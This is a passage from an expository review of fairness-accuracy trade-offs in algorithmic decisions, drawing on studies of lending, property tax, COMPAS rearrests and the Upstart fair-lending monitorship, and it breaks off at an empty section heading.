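Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, work out what a lender can learn about its frontier when some outcomes are missing. They compare models on accuracy in each group and on the gap between the groups. When disparity means the gap in approval rates, it depends only on decisions, so the missing outcomes make only the accuracy figures uncertain.

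Their first method makes no assumption about why outcomes are missing:

1. Assume that the current model is right about every person whose outcome is missing.
2. Look for a model that dominates it under that assumption.
3. If one exists, the current model is off the frontier whatever the missing outcomes really were.

The first step makes the assumption least favorable to any alternative model. It counts the current model as right wherever the two models disagree about a person with no recorded outcome, so any other outcomes could only help the alternative. Liu and colleagues also prove that a single alternative then works for every possible set of missing outcomes, and they show how to calculate the smallest accuracy gain it must bring to both groups.

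Suppose loan officers once approved 60 of 100 applicants who had the same features, and 55 of the 60 repaid. The current model would refuse all 100. The other 40 have no recorded outcome, but even if they would all have defaulted, approving everyone would be right 55 times, against 45 for refusing everyone. If this is true within each group, and such applicants are common enough in Group B for their approval to narrow the gap, the lender should switch to approving them, even without knowing whether the other 40 would have repaid.

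If only 45 of the 60 had repaid, the number of good applicants could be anywhere from 45 to 85, and the test would be inconclusive. Failing to find a better model is therefore weak evidence for the current one, because it shows only that the current model would be on the frontier under at least one possible set of values for the missing outcomes.

The second method locates the frontier exactly but assumes more, namely that among applicants with the same recorded features, those with observed outcomes are as likely to repay as the rest. The lender can then weight each observed borrower to also represent similar applicants who were refused. If officers approved 20% of a certain kind of applicant, each of those borrowers counts five times.

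This assumption fails if the officers relied on something they did not record, such as an impression from an interview. It holds by design if the lender makes some decisions by lottery, with odds that depend only on recorded features. Both methods need some observed outcomes for every kind of applicant, so neither helps with the kinds the lender has always refused. The October 2026 version of the paper does not yet apply either method to real data.

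### Searching for a fairer model or moving the thresholds

Even with good labels, a loss of accuracy may come from how the lender looked for a fairer model. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) compares several approaches on four public-interest problems. In each, an organisation can help or inspect only a fixed number of cases and wants to choose those at highest risk.

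| Programme | Cases | Outcome to predict | Places | Groups compared by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | 61,192 | Jail booking within 12 months | 500 | Race |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | 4,593 | Violation within a year | 500 | Median income |
| Student support, El Salvador | 801,242 | Not returning to school the next year | 10,000 | Age relative to grade |
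| School crowdfunding, DonorsChoose | 210,310 | Project not fully funded within 4 months | 1,000 | Poverty level |

They measured utility by precision, the share of selected cases that went on to have the outcome, and disparity by the ratio of the groups' true positive rates, where 1 means equality. They trained each model on earlier years and tested it on later ones. The models with the best precision had disparities of 30% to 100%.

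One approach was to train many models and choose a fairer one, either by capping disparity or by limiting the loss of precision. On the crowdfunding data, this could remove the disparity only by giving up nearly half the precision. For mental health outreach, the disparity ratio still averaged 1.27 after a large loss of precision. For housing inspections, no cap or limit reduced the disparity.

The other approach kept the most precise model and gave each group its own threshold, so that true positive rates matched while the total number of places stayed the same. This eliminated the disparity in most cases, with a negligible loss of precision in all four programmes. Lamba and colleagues report that their related work, including a 2021 study led by Rodolfa, found little or no loss from similar thresholds in several policy settings.

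The crowdfunding result therefore depended on which models were compared. None of them was both precise and fair as trained, but adjusting the thresholds of the most precise one produced a model that was both. If a comparison of finished models shows a loss of accuracy, a lender should at least test group-specific thresholds on the best of those models before accepting the loss, even if the law or its own policy would stop it from deploying the result.

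The fixed number of places helps explain why the thresholds reduce precision so little. The organisation can close the gap by swapping people near the cut-off, without helping anyone at low risk. Suppose it replaces 50 people in one group who have a 62% risk with 50 in the other who have a 58% risk. It can expect to make 2 fewer correct selections (50 × 0.04) out of 500, which lowers precision by 0.4 percentage points. Lamba and colleagues found that any such losses were smaller than the ordinary variation in the models' performance over time.

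The same feature explains why a method that builds fairness into training reduced disparity only slightly in three programmes and increased it in the fourth. The method equalises error rates at the model's built-in decision boundary, but the organisations select a fixed number of the highest-risk cases, which puts the cut-off somewhere else. A team should therefore measure disparity at the cut-off it will use.

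These results apply most directly to programmes that offer help to a small share of the people who need it. A lender that can approve every good applicant does not have many equally strong candidates at its threshold. The Kansas model predicts jail bookings, so uneven policing could affect its labels too.

### Gains from better data

More informative data can improve accuracy and fairness together. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) studied how US counties value homes for property tax, using 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023 in 95% of counties. An assessment is accurate if it matches the home's sale price. It is unfair, or regressive, if owners of cheaper homes pay tax on a larger share of their home's value.

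Poor data makes assessments regressive because an assessor who knows little about a home will guess something close to the average. Suppose one home is worth $100,000 and another $300,000, and the assessor values both at $200,000. At a tax rate of 1%, each owner pays $2,000, which is 2% of the cheaper home's value and 0.67% of the other's. If better data leads the assessor to value them at $130,000 and $270,000, the errors shrink and the tax becomes fairer, with rates of 1.3% and 0.9%.

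This doesn't have to happen. For one common measure of regressivity, and two models with the same average error on a log scale, Smith and colleagues show that

change in fairness ∝ (change in the variance of predictions) − (change in mean squared error)

A more accurate model can therefore be less fair only if its predictions are also less spread out. Appeals can similarly make property assessments more accurate but less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct real errors, but the corrections mostly benefit the rich.

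Two experiments tested what usually happens:

- In 2,059 counties, the team compared a simple model that used three features of each property with one that used every available feature. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them.
- In 1,619 counties without caps on assessment increases, the team added neighbourhood data from the Census Bureau to a model based on existing assessments. Both measures changed significantly in 238 counties, and both improved in 229.

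The second experiment is more useful because it starts from the assessments counties actually use. It also found no significant joint change in most counties, so free neighbourhood data is far from a remedy for every county.

Accuracy and fairness are more likely to agree in property assessment because, under the definition of fairness used here, a perfectly accurate assessment is also perfectly fair. Perfectly accurate decisions would still produce unequal approval rates when base rates differ between groups. Current assessments also leave much room for improvement, since on one measure they were regressive in 98% of counties. Smith and colleagues accept that trade-offs may be more common where assessors are already close to the accuracy-fairness frontier. Sale prices may also be biased labels, because buyers pay less for comparable homes in majority-black neighbourhoods. Smith and colleagues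 argue that moving assessments closer to those prices would still help, since owners there are currently overtaxed.

### Rearrest and the criminal justice data

The hardest case is a large measured loss of accuracy on a disputed label. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a range of models on the COMPAS data and compared the most accurate with one that satisfied demographic parity. Accuracy fell from 76.0% to 52.5% for black people and from 81.9% to 78.2% for everyone else. But the models were predicting COMPAS's own risk score, split into high and low, because the dataset did not record who reoffended.

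They then used follow-up data on rearrests within two years. Their counts give the first and third rows of this table, and the other two rows follow from the same counts:

| Rule | Accuracy, black people | Accuracy, others |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate model | 72.6% | 75.8% |
| Everyone rated low-risk | 57.8% | 71.3% |
| Demographic parity model | 59.4% | 72.4% |
| Most accurate model, with random switches to reach parity | 63.4% | 75.8% |

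The parity model rated 607 of 621 black people and 614 of 623 others as low-risk. It equalised the rates by rating almost everyone low-risk, so it is hardly more accurate than a rule that does this for everyone. The last row shows that this was unnecessary, because randomly switching 136 of the 218 black people whom the most accurate model rated high-risk to low-risk would equalise the rates with fewer errors in both groups than the parity model makes. Random switching is itself an inefficient way to reach parity, so even when accuracy is measured by recorded rearrests, the parity model loses far more of it than parity requires.

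Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that a model may become worse at predicting arrests without becoming worse at predicting crime. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, particularly a violent one, but the data record arrests, and police arrest black people more often for the same conduct. Survey figures suggest, for example, that black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests. On this view, a fairness constraint does not reduce public safety if it corrects for no more than the bias in the arrest data.

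That condition is reasonable, but the study cannot show that the parity model meets it, because nobody has data on true offending. The authors acknowledge that a constraint could overcorrect. In the follow-up data, 42% of black people and 29% of the other group were rearrested, so parity would be the right correction only if uneven policing accounted for the whole difference. The parity model also does much more than adjust for race, because it rates nearly everyone low-risk, including 171 of the 179 people in the other group who were rearrested.

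Their results for equalised odds are more encouraging. That constraint reduced accuracy, measured against rearrests, by about 0.3 points for black people and 1 point for others. But it only partly closed the gap between the groups in the share rated low-risk, which fell from 17 points to 5 among people who were not rearrested and only from 26 to 21 among those who were.

### Choosing the baseline

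Much of the disagreement between these studies arises because they compare the fairer model with different baselines. The lender in the earlier worked example could reach 75% accuracy with a 60-point gap in approval rates, or 67% with no gap. Suppose its current model has 65% accuracy and a 30-point gap. Moving to the best parity rule would remove the gap and raise accuracy by 2 points. That rule is still 8 points less accurate than the most accurate rule available.

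Smith and colleagues ask the first kind of question in their Census experiment, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai ask the second. A lender needs to answer both. It has to compare a change with current practice to see whether anyone would be worse off than today, and with the best available model to see what it gives up by choosing fairness over further accuracy.

If a lender adds new information and finds a model that is fairer and more accurate than its old one, it has moved to a new frontier. But the most accurate model it could train with that information may still have a gap between groups. The property tax study shows that better data can improve both fairness and accuracy, which is a good reason to invest in data before giving up accuracy for fairness. It doesn't show that the trade-off would then disappear.

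The measured loss also depends on how utility is defined. Precision among 500 selected people ignores everyone below the cut-off, so a model can replace some of those selected with little loss of precision. Overall accuracy counts every decision, including those about people whom a parity rule approves even though the model predicts a bad outcome. A lender that loses several times as much from a default as it gains from a repaid loan would see a different cost again. Any difference smaller than the random variation between training runs should count as no difference.

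### The cost that remains

Suppose the labels are sound, the outcomes are complete and the lender has searched well. If the single most accurate model has a disparity, then every model without one is less accurate. Liu and colleagues prove a more general version for accuracy measured separately in each group. Under a smoothness condition, fairness and accuracy will sometimes conflict unless every model that makes the best possible trade-off between the two groups' error rates already has zero disparity. Few real problems are likely to meet this zero-disparity condition.

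As the lender's label-space limit showed, even perfect prediction would not remove the cost of demographic parity. In general, the smallest possible error rate is

(share of the smaller group) × (difference in base rates)

With the rearrest rates above and two groups of nearly equal size, this minimum loss is 0.5 × 13.5, or about 6.7 points. If recorded rearrests were a true measure of offending, no method could achieve parity with an accuracy above 93.3%, however much data it used. Equal opportunity and equalised odds have no such minimum, so better information can reduce the accuracy lost in meeting them.

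The cost also remains when a difference in base rates has an unjust cause. People whom past discrimination left with less wealth may default more often because they have no savings to fall back on. The record of their defaults is then accurate, and a lender that approves more of them will see more defaults, which also harm the borrowers. With the managers who overlooked qualified applicants, the fairer model corrected a mistake. Here the lender, or the public, would be paying to offset a real disadvantage, which may still be the right thing to do.

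The loss of accuracy depends on how much of the gap the lender closes, because each further reduction loses more accuracy as the lender nears parity. If applicants' repayment probabilities are spread evenly around the threshold, closing half the gap loses only a quarter as much accuracy as closing all of it.

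## What a single frontier leaves out

Even with sound labels and a thorough search, a lender that picks a model from one frontier is judging it by two numbers. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) formalizes this in the usual way, representing each model by its accuracy and the absolute size of its disparity. Once the lender has decided what each axis measures, its choice is one-dimensional, because it can only move along the frontier by changing λ or the cap.

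Most of the decisions about values come before that. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, list six:

- how to measure the benefit to the decision-maker
- how to measure the benefit or harm to the people affected
- which groups to compare
- which features give people a moral claim to equal consideration
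- whether justice means equality or something else, such as doing the best for the worst-off group
- how strongly to pursue fairness when it conflicts with the decision-maker's goal

Only the last of these is a position on the curve.

### Two rules at the same point

If we know the sizes and base rates of two groups, we can describe a classifier's results with four numbers: a true positive rate and a false positive rate for each group. Accuracy and disparity reduce these to two numbers, so very different models can appear at the same point on the frontier.

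The applicants in the lender's earlier worked example show this. The most accurate rule approved 80 people in Group A and 20 in Group B, a gap of 60 points. To halve the gap, the lender has to change 30 decisions. It could refuse up to 20 people in Group A who have a 60% chance of repaying, or approve up to 30 people in Group B who have a 40% chance. Every one of these changes loses 0.2 expected correct decisions, so any 30 of them lead to the same point on the plot. Here are two ways to do it:

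| | Generous rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in Group A | 80 | 60 |
| Approved in Group B | 50 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 72% | 72% |
| Gap in approval rates | 30 points | 30 points |
| Good applicants approved, Group A | 94% | 75% |
| Good applicants approved, Group B | 74% | 53% |
| Expected defaults | 42 | 22 |

Both rules are on the frontier, but they differ in ways that would probably matter to a lender. The generous rule leads to 40 more loans and is better for good applicants in both groups, while the strict rule leads to about half as many defaults.

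Models at the same point on the plot can differ in other ways. The plot uses absolute disparity, so a rule that favoured Group B by 30 points would look the same as one that favoured Group A by the same amount. One model might rely on income and another on postcode. *Visual Model Selection using Feature Importance Clusters in Fairness-Performance Similarity Optimized Space* (2025) therefore places models on the usual plot and marks clusters that rely on similar features. Two models at the same point may also make different decisions about the same person.

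### Choosing the fairness measure

A model on the frontier for one measure of disparity can be off it for another, as with the lender's four original candidates. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, trained models with eight measures, each a ratio in which 1 means parity. The eight come from three choices: whether to compare whole groups or matched individuals, whether to treat existing differences in qualifications as legitimate or as something to correct, and whether to count everyone or only people who merit the positive outcome.

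One of their tests used the MEPS data to predict frequent medical visits. They trained models on a weighted mix of two measures. The group measure compares the average predicted probability for non-white and white patients. The individual measure pairs non-white patients with white patients who have similar physical health scores, and compares the predictions for those who needed frequent care.

| Weight on individual measure | Individual measure | Group measure | Accuracy |
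|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.92 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.93 | 85.1% |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.95 | 85.4% |

On a plot of accuracy against the group measure, the model in the last row dominates the other two, so a team using that plot would discard them. Yet it has by far the worst score on the individual measure, 0.72, which is below the 0.8 threshold in the US guideline on employee selection that inspired these ratios. The COMPAS results show the same pattern, but they are best treated as an illustration, because the unconstrained model's accuracy of almost 97% is far above what other studies of that dataset report.

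Fairness measures do not always conflict. On COMPAS, Rahman and colleagues found that once nearly all the weight was on the group measure, shifting the remaining weight to it made both measures worse. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates how a system's fairness develops over time, found that for any pair of metrics it considered, some configuration was nearly optimal on both, though a configuration that suits one pair may not suit the others.

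The severity of the conflict also varies between datasets. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) compared demographic parity with consistency, which requires similar people to receive similar decisions. On Adult, halving the shortfall on either one reduced accuracy by 2%. On COMPAS, even small improvements could reduce accuracy by nearly 33%. A lender can't know in advance how severe the conflict will be on its own data, so it should score every candidate model on each measure it might have to defend.

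### How a model closes the gap

A lender can narrow a gap by helping the worse-off group or by harming the better-off one. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call it levelling down when a method harms a better-off group only to reduce the disparity, without helping anyone else. In the extreme case, every group ends up worse off.

Suppose a screening model finds 80% of cancers in Group A and 60% in Group B. Two changes would each reduce the gap from 20 points to 5:

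| Change | Cancers found, Group A | Cancers found, Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Screen Group B more carefully | 80% | 75% |
| Screen Group A less carefully | 65% | 60% |

The second change helps nobody with cancer, but it can look better on a plot of accuracy and disparity. Suppose each group has 10,000 people, 100 of them with cancer, and finding 15 more cancers means 200 more false alarms. Screening Group B more carefully then adds 15 correct decisions and 200 wrong ones, which lowers accuracy by 0.9 points. Screening Group A less carefully does the reverse and raises accuracy by 0.9 points. The levelled-down model therefore dominates both the alternative and the original.

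Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to measuring fairness only as a difference between groups, which they call "strict egalitarianism by default". They propose requiring minimum rates instead, such as detecting at least 75% of cancers in every group, which the levelled-down model would fail to do.

The lender's strict rule is a milder case. It refuses 20 people in Group A whom the most accurate rule would approve, although the lender could have made the extra loans in Group B without refusing them. If the lender could make only 100 loans, each extra loan in Group B would mean one fewer in Group A. The loss would then be a transfer, which may be justified, rather than levelling down.

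How often does this happen in practice? Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight bias mitigation methods on 44 tasks, which combined five datasets of ordinary tabular records with four types of model. In the 32 tasks with a single protected attribute, they compared each group's results before and after mitigation, which gave 256 comparisons:

| Share of positive decisions | Rose significantly | Fell significantly |
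|---|---|---|
| Privileged group | 7% | 52% |
| Unprivileged group | 64% | 3% |

Reweighing, for example, reduced the privileged group's average rate from 48.9% to 44.6% and raised the other group's from 34.8% to 38.5%. Chen and colleagues call this pattern zero-sum and contrast it with earlier studies of image and language models, where mitigation made privileged groups worse off without helping the others. One possible reason for the difference is that large image models fit their training data almost perfectly but do not stay fair on new data. The tabular models made errors on 9% of their training data and behaved similarly on new data.

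The study's follow-up indicates that one group can gain without the other losing, contrary to what "zero-sum" suggests. Chen and colleagues applied the best method, MirrorFair, only to the unprivileged group and left the privileged group's decisions unchanged. The unprivileged group did as well as before, accuracy was about the same, and the overall share of positive decisions was only one percentage point higher than with the ordinary version. So at least part of the privileged group's loss was avoidable, provided the decision-maker could accept slightly more positive decisions, and that part was levelling down by Mittelstadt and colleagues' definition.

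The variant still had a significantly larger gap in approval rates in 16 of the 32 tasks and a smaller one in only 1, so a team that plotted accuracy against disparity would have rejected it. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) avoids this by comparing models on each group's error separately, so that a model counts as efficient only if nobody can improve one group's result without harming another's. A simpler precaution is to list each group's rates beside every point on the plot.

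### Decisions and their consequences

Chen and colleagues count every positive decision as a benefit, including a loan to someone who will default. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *First-See-Then-Design*. They give the lender a utility function based on interest and losses from default, and give applicants a separate one. For German Credit, an applicant gains 10 from a loan they repay and loses 5 from one they default on. An applicant who is refused loses 1 if they would have repaid and nothing otherwise. Fairness then depends on each group's average welfare. An egalitarian score measures the gap between the averages, and a Rawlsian score, named after the philosopher John Rawls, depends only on the worse-off group's average.

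Gupta and colleagues found the rules with the best combinations of accuracy and equal opportunity, then scored those rules on profit and welfare. The rules covered only a small part of the available range of profit and welfare outcomes, and rules chosen directly for profit and welfare often did better.

The lender's applicants help to explain why. With the values above, a loan is worth 15p − 5 on average to someone with repayment probability p, and a refusal is worth −p. A loan therefore leaves an applicant better off on average if p is above 0.31, whereas the most accurate rule refuses everyone below 0.5. All four of these rules are on the lender's frontier for accuracy and demographic parity:

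| Approved in A and B | Accuracy | Gap in approval rates | Average welfare, A | Average welfare, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 50 (generous) | 72% | 30 points | 4.96 | 1.60 |
| 60 and 30 (strict) | 72% | 30 points | 4.04 | 1.32 |
| 60 and 50 | 70% | 10 points | 4.04 | 1.60 |
| 60 and 60 | 67% | 0 points | 4.04 | 1.42 |

Moving from a 10-point gap to full parity makes Group B worse off, because 8 of the 10 extra borrowers are expected to default. The generous rule is at least as good for both groups as any other rule in the table.

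But measuring welfare does not prevent levelling down. The strict rule is worse than the generous one for both groups but has a smaller welfare gap, so it does better on the egalitarian score, although the generous rule does better on the Rawlsian score. On the German Credit data, a lender with a separate threshold for each group could keep about 98% of its maximum utility under the Rawlsian score, but less than 75% if it had to eliminate the egalitarian gap.

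Gupta and colleagues also let the lender decide partly at random near the threshold. Across their five datasets, this often improved the options under the egalitarian score and made little difference under the Rawlsian one.

The German Credit figures are weak evidence about real borrowers. The dataset has only 1,000 records, and the sex codes used to compare men with women are faulty. The repayment probabilities came from a network that classified 98% of its training cases correctly but only 72% of new ones. The study acknowledges that its welfare values are also assumptions, and recommends testing other values and involving the people affected. These weaknesses don't change the logical point that a rule can be optimal for accuracy and equal opportunity without being optimal for anyone's welfare.

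### Whether a formal trade-off shows a conflict of values

Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, makes a broader objection. The formal trade-off follows logically because a fairness constraint removes some models from consideration, and the most accurate remaining model cannot be more accurate than the most accurate model overall. People often conclude from this that fairness itself conflicts with good decisions, but Fazelpour argues that this conclusion needs further assumptions, which fall into three groups.

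The measures must be valid. If a hospital uses past spending on care as a stand-in for medical need, and black patients have received less care than they needed, a model can predict spending accurately and still miss patients who are sick. The lender had the same problem with biased labels.

The model's properties must also carry over to the whole decision system, which often includes people. Fazelpour gives an example with two equally common types of case and the following error scores:

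| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Overall | Best team with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| Uneven model | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Human expert | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 | |

The uneven model is less accurate alone, but it does well on the types of case that the expert handles poorly. If each case goes to whichever of the two handles that type better, the expert and the uneven model are more accurate together than the expert and the other model. Similarly, several fair components can combine into an unfair system.

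Finally, the trade-off must hold up over time. A lender that approves people who cannot repay may close a gap between groups this year but widen it later, when defaults damage those borrowers' credit records. Conversely, research on workplaces suggests that moving towards demographic parity can hurt a very uniform team's performance at first but improve it once the team is more diverse.

These points show that a conflict on the plot does not establish a conflict of values, though there may still be one. The team example assumes that someone knows which cases to send to whom, and it concerns accuracy alone. Once the lender measures accuracy and disparity for the whole system, it can draw a new frontier, which may also show a trade-off. If a lender makes decisions automatically, has sound repayment records and cares about equal approval rates for their own sake, different base rates still force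 it to choose between accuracy and equal approval rates. Fazelpour accepts that real tensions remain and adds others, such as the delays that wider participation can cause.

Conversely, the absence of a trade-off on the plot does not prove that the underlying values are compatible. In the cancer example, accuracy and measured fairness improved together while more people went undiagnosed.

### The case for keeping the curve

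Despite these omissions, a two-axis plot is easy to read. A manager, a regulator and an applicants' group can look at the same picture and argue about where on the curve the lender should be. The curve also lets them see the options before they choose. Hertweck and colleagues point out that the alternative, building a weight into training, forces people to set the weight before they know how large the trade-off is.

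The curve also shows whether another available model is more accurate than the lender's and has a smaller disparity. If so, the lender needs a good reason to keep its own. Wilms and Heitz connect this with discrimination law, where a court may ask whether the decision-maker could have met its goal with less inequality. A practice that would have done this is called a less discriminatory alternative, and looking for one means comparing practices on only two measures, how well they meet the goal and how much inequality they produce.

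The curve also shows how many more errors a policy would cause. In the lender's example, closing the last 10 points of the gap means 6 more wrong decisions among 200 applicants. People may disagree about whether closing the gap justifies those errors, but they can at least use the same number when they discuss it.

Better axes can fix some of these omissions. Gupta and colleagues still use a two-axis plot, with the lender's utility on one axis and a welfare-based fairness score on the other. In the cancer example, the levelled-down model would score worse on an axis that gave enough weight to missed cancers. But each added axis makes it harder for one model to dominate another, as happened with the lender's four candidates.

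The lender should not delete dominated models until it has settled its criteria. Deleting them earlier would have removed both the MEPS model with the best individual score and the MirrorFair variant that spared the privileged group.

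## Which models count as equally accurate

Few lenders would reject a model that halved the disparity just because it was 0.1 percentage points less accurate than the best one, but many would if it were 5 points less accurate. A lender has to choose a threshold between those figures, below which a difference in accuracy is too small to matter.

The models that fall within that tolerance make up the near-equal set, also called the Rashomon set after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If m* is the most accurate model available and ε (epsilon) is the tolerance, the set is

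R(ε) = all models m for which accuracy(m) ≥ accuracy(m*) − ε

### Why the set matters

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) argue in *Model Multiplicity* that a developer who finds many equally accurate models can choose among them on fairness, robustness or interpretability without losing accuracy. A developer who looks only at accuracy may accept an unnecessary disparity or hide deliberate discrimination behind the choice of model. Black and colleagues also warn that equally accurate models can give the same person different decisions.

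The set can be enormous. In the worked example with known repayment probabilities, the most accurate rule was right 75% of the time and had a 60-point gap in approval rates. There are about 34 billion ways to decide those 200 cases with an expected accuracy of at least 74%, and the smallest gap among them is 50 points. Most of them treat similar applicants differently for no reason, so few are models anyone would train.

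That figure of 50 comes straight from the frontier. Choosing the fairest model in the near-equal set means minimising disparity subject to a floor on accuracy, which is the earlier capped problem turned round. What a given tolerance buys therefore depends on how steep the frontier is near its most accurate end. When repayment probabilities are spread evenly around the threshold, the accuracy lost grows with the square of the gap closed, so

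share of the gap closed = √(ε/C)

where C is the accuracy lost at full parity. If parity would cost 8 points, a tolerance of half a point closes a quarter of the gap.

A lender won't get this benefit by picking a model from the set at random. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, including 100 with exactly a 50% chance of repaying. Every way of deciding those 200 cases has the same expected accuracy. If the lender tosses a coin for each, it will approve about 50 in each group, and the gap in approval rates will typically vary by only about 0.7 points from one set of tosses to the next. If it instead approves all 100 of these applicants in Group B and none in Group A, the gap moves 10 points from the coin-toss average. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) studies the mathematics of such sets, including their size and how to sample from them, and concludes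 that developers need to look for the fair models deliberately.

### How to set the tolerance

Measured accuracy is itself uncertain, because it comes from a limited number of test cases. If a model gets 80% of 2,000 cases right, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000) = 0.0089

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.8 points, on either side of the estimate, so the model's true accuracy plausibly lies between 78.2% and 81.8%. Another model in that range is not necessarily as accurate as the first.

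That would be too generous, because the two models face the same test cases. A batch with many hard cases lowers both scores, and this shared luck cancels out when the lender looks at the difference. In a yes-or-no task, exactly one model is right whenever the two disagree, so only the disagreements matter. Let b be the number of cases that only the first model gets right, c the number that only the second gets right, and n the number of test cases. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

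√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose the second model scores 79%, and the two disagree on 100 of the 2,000 cases, with b = 60 and c = 40. The first model's advantage is 1 point, give or take 0.98, so it is probably real. If the lender had tested the models on separate samples of 2,000, the margin would have been 2.5 points, and the same advantage would have been weak evidence of a real difference. Pairing helps less when the models disagree more often. With 400 disagreements, the margin would be almost 2 points.

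Neither calculation shows whether a difference in accuracy is large enough to matter. With enough test cases, a paired comparison will detect a difference of a hundredth of a point. With only 500 cases, the interval around a single model's accuracy widens to 3.5 points either way. The size of the test set shouldn't affect an applicant's chances of a fair decision, but a lender that used this interval as the tolerance could make a poor model count as equally accurate just by testing it on less data.

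A better procedure is to set the tolerance first, based on the consequences of an error, and then use the paired comparison to check whether the alternative model's shortfall stays within it. Medical researchers do something similar when they test whether a cheaper drug is "non-inferior" to an established one. In the example, the second model's shortfall could plausibly be as large as 1.98 points. A lender with a tolerance of 2 points can accept that, but one with a tolerance of 1.5 points needs more test cases to decide.

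The harm an error causes also limits how large an accuracy gap can be before two models no longer count as "nearly equal". A difference of one percentage point means 2 extra mistakes among 200 applicants, but 10,000 among a million.

### Less discriminatory alternatives in US law

The same question arises in different terms in American discrimination law, which distinguishes disparate treatment, or intentional or explicit discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without justification. The main statutes in lending are the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and, for housing, the Fair Housing Act. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment.

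A disparate-impact case traditionally has three steps, as Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) sets out:

1. The plaintiff shows that the practice disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need.

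The third step requires a tolerance, but neither courts nor agencies have put a number on it. Some courts ask for an alternative that is "equally effective", a phrase from a 1989 Supreme Court employment case, *Wards Cove*. Read literally, the phrase sets ε at zero, but at least one court took it to mean comparable, not identical. The federal housing department declined to use the phrase in its 2013 rule, which required only that the alternative could serve the defendant's interests. Under the official commentary on ECOA's regulations, the test was whether the need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means. Relman Colfax knew of no case that applied any of these tests to models like the ones in its review.

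The near-equal set is especially important for lenders because the law largely bars them from using group-specific thresholds, which did so well in earlier comparisons. Those thresholds require information about each applicant's race or sex, and using either one, or a close proxy, as a variable in a credit model is disparate treatment, with narrow exceptions. A lender can, however, train many models that ignore the protected attribute, measure the disparity of each, and adopt a fairer one.

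### The Upstart monitorship

The fullest public account of such a search is about Upstart, whose machine-learning model assesses and prices consumer loans for banks and investors. The model used unconventional data, including where applicants went to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of colleges serving mainly black or Hispanic students paid more than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed the findings.

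After talks, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, agreed on December 1, 2020 to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Statistical and technical specialists from two other firms joined its team. Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by their graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the figures so that minority-serving colleges had the same average as the rest.

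The monitor found no quantitative evidence that any single variable was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, but its method could not rule out proxies that the model formed by combining variables.

The monitor compared approval rates using the adverse impact ratio, which divides the protected group's approval rate by the comparison group's. (The lender in the first example approved 20% of Group B and 60% of Group A, a ratio of 0.33.) Under a long-standing rule of thumb in employment, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign, but the monitor chose a stricter threshold of 0.90. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in early 2021 and still was in early 2022. Women and Hispanic applicants also had lower approval rates than their comparison groups in 2022, but their ratios stayed above 0.90. Differences in interest rates were too small to count under the monitor's criteria.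 The public reports omit the exact ratios as commercially sensitive.

Under Relman Colfax's method, the disparity triggered a search for alternative models. The firm did not treat the disparity as proof of a violation, and noted that such gaps were not unusual in its experience with other credit models.

The team tried many combinations of Upstart's existing variables and many training settings, and measured the error and disparity of each resulting model. The team would recommend an alternative only if it passed ordinary validation checks, created no significant new disparity for another group, worsened no existing disparity, and did not become noticeably less accurate for some groups. The requirement that caused trouble was that the alternative's performance also could not be "meaningfully worse" than the current model's.

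Upstart measured performance with an error score that combined the risks of default and early repayment. It calculated the score by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five equal parts. The model trains on four parts and predicts the fifth, and this repeats until each part has been predicted once. The average of the five scores had a standard error of 10 points, so a new five-part split would have about a 68% chance of giving an average within 10 points of the reported one, and a 95% chance of one within 20.

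Relman Colfax proposed the narrower range as the tolerance. Two candidates show how it worked:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Within the 10-point allowance | Yes | No |
| Approval ratios | Better for black and Hispanic applicants | Better still, with every group at 0.90 or above |
| Change in accepted loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in partners' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

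The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2. Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor instead recommended that Upstart apply the same method to future versions.

### The impasse over accuracy

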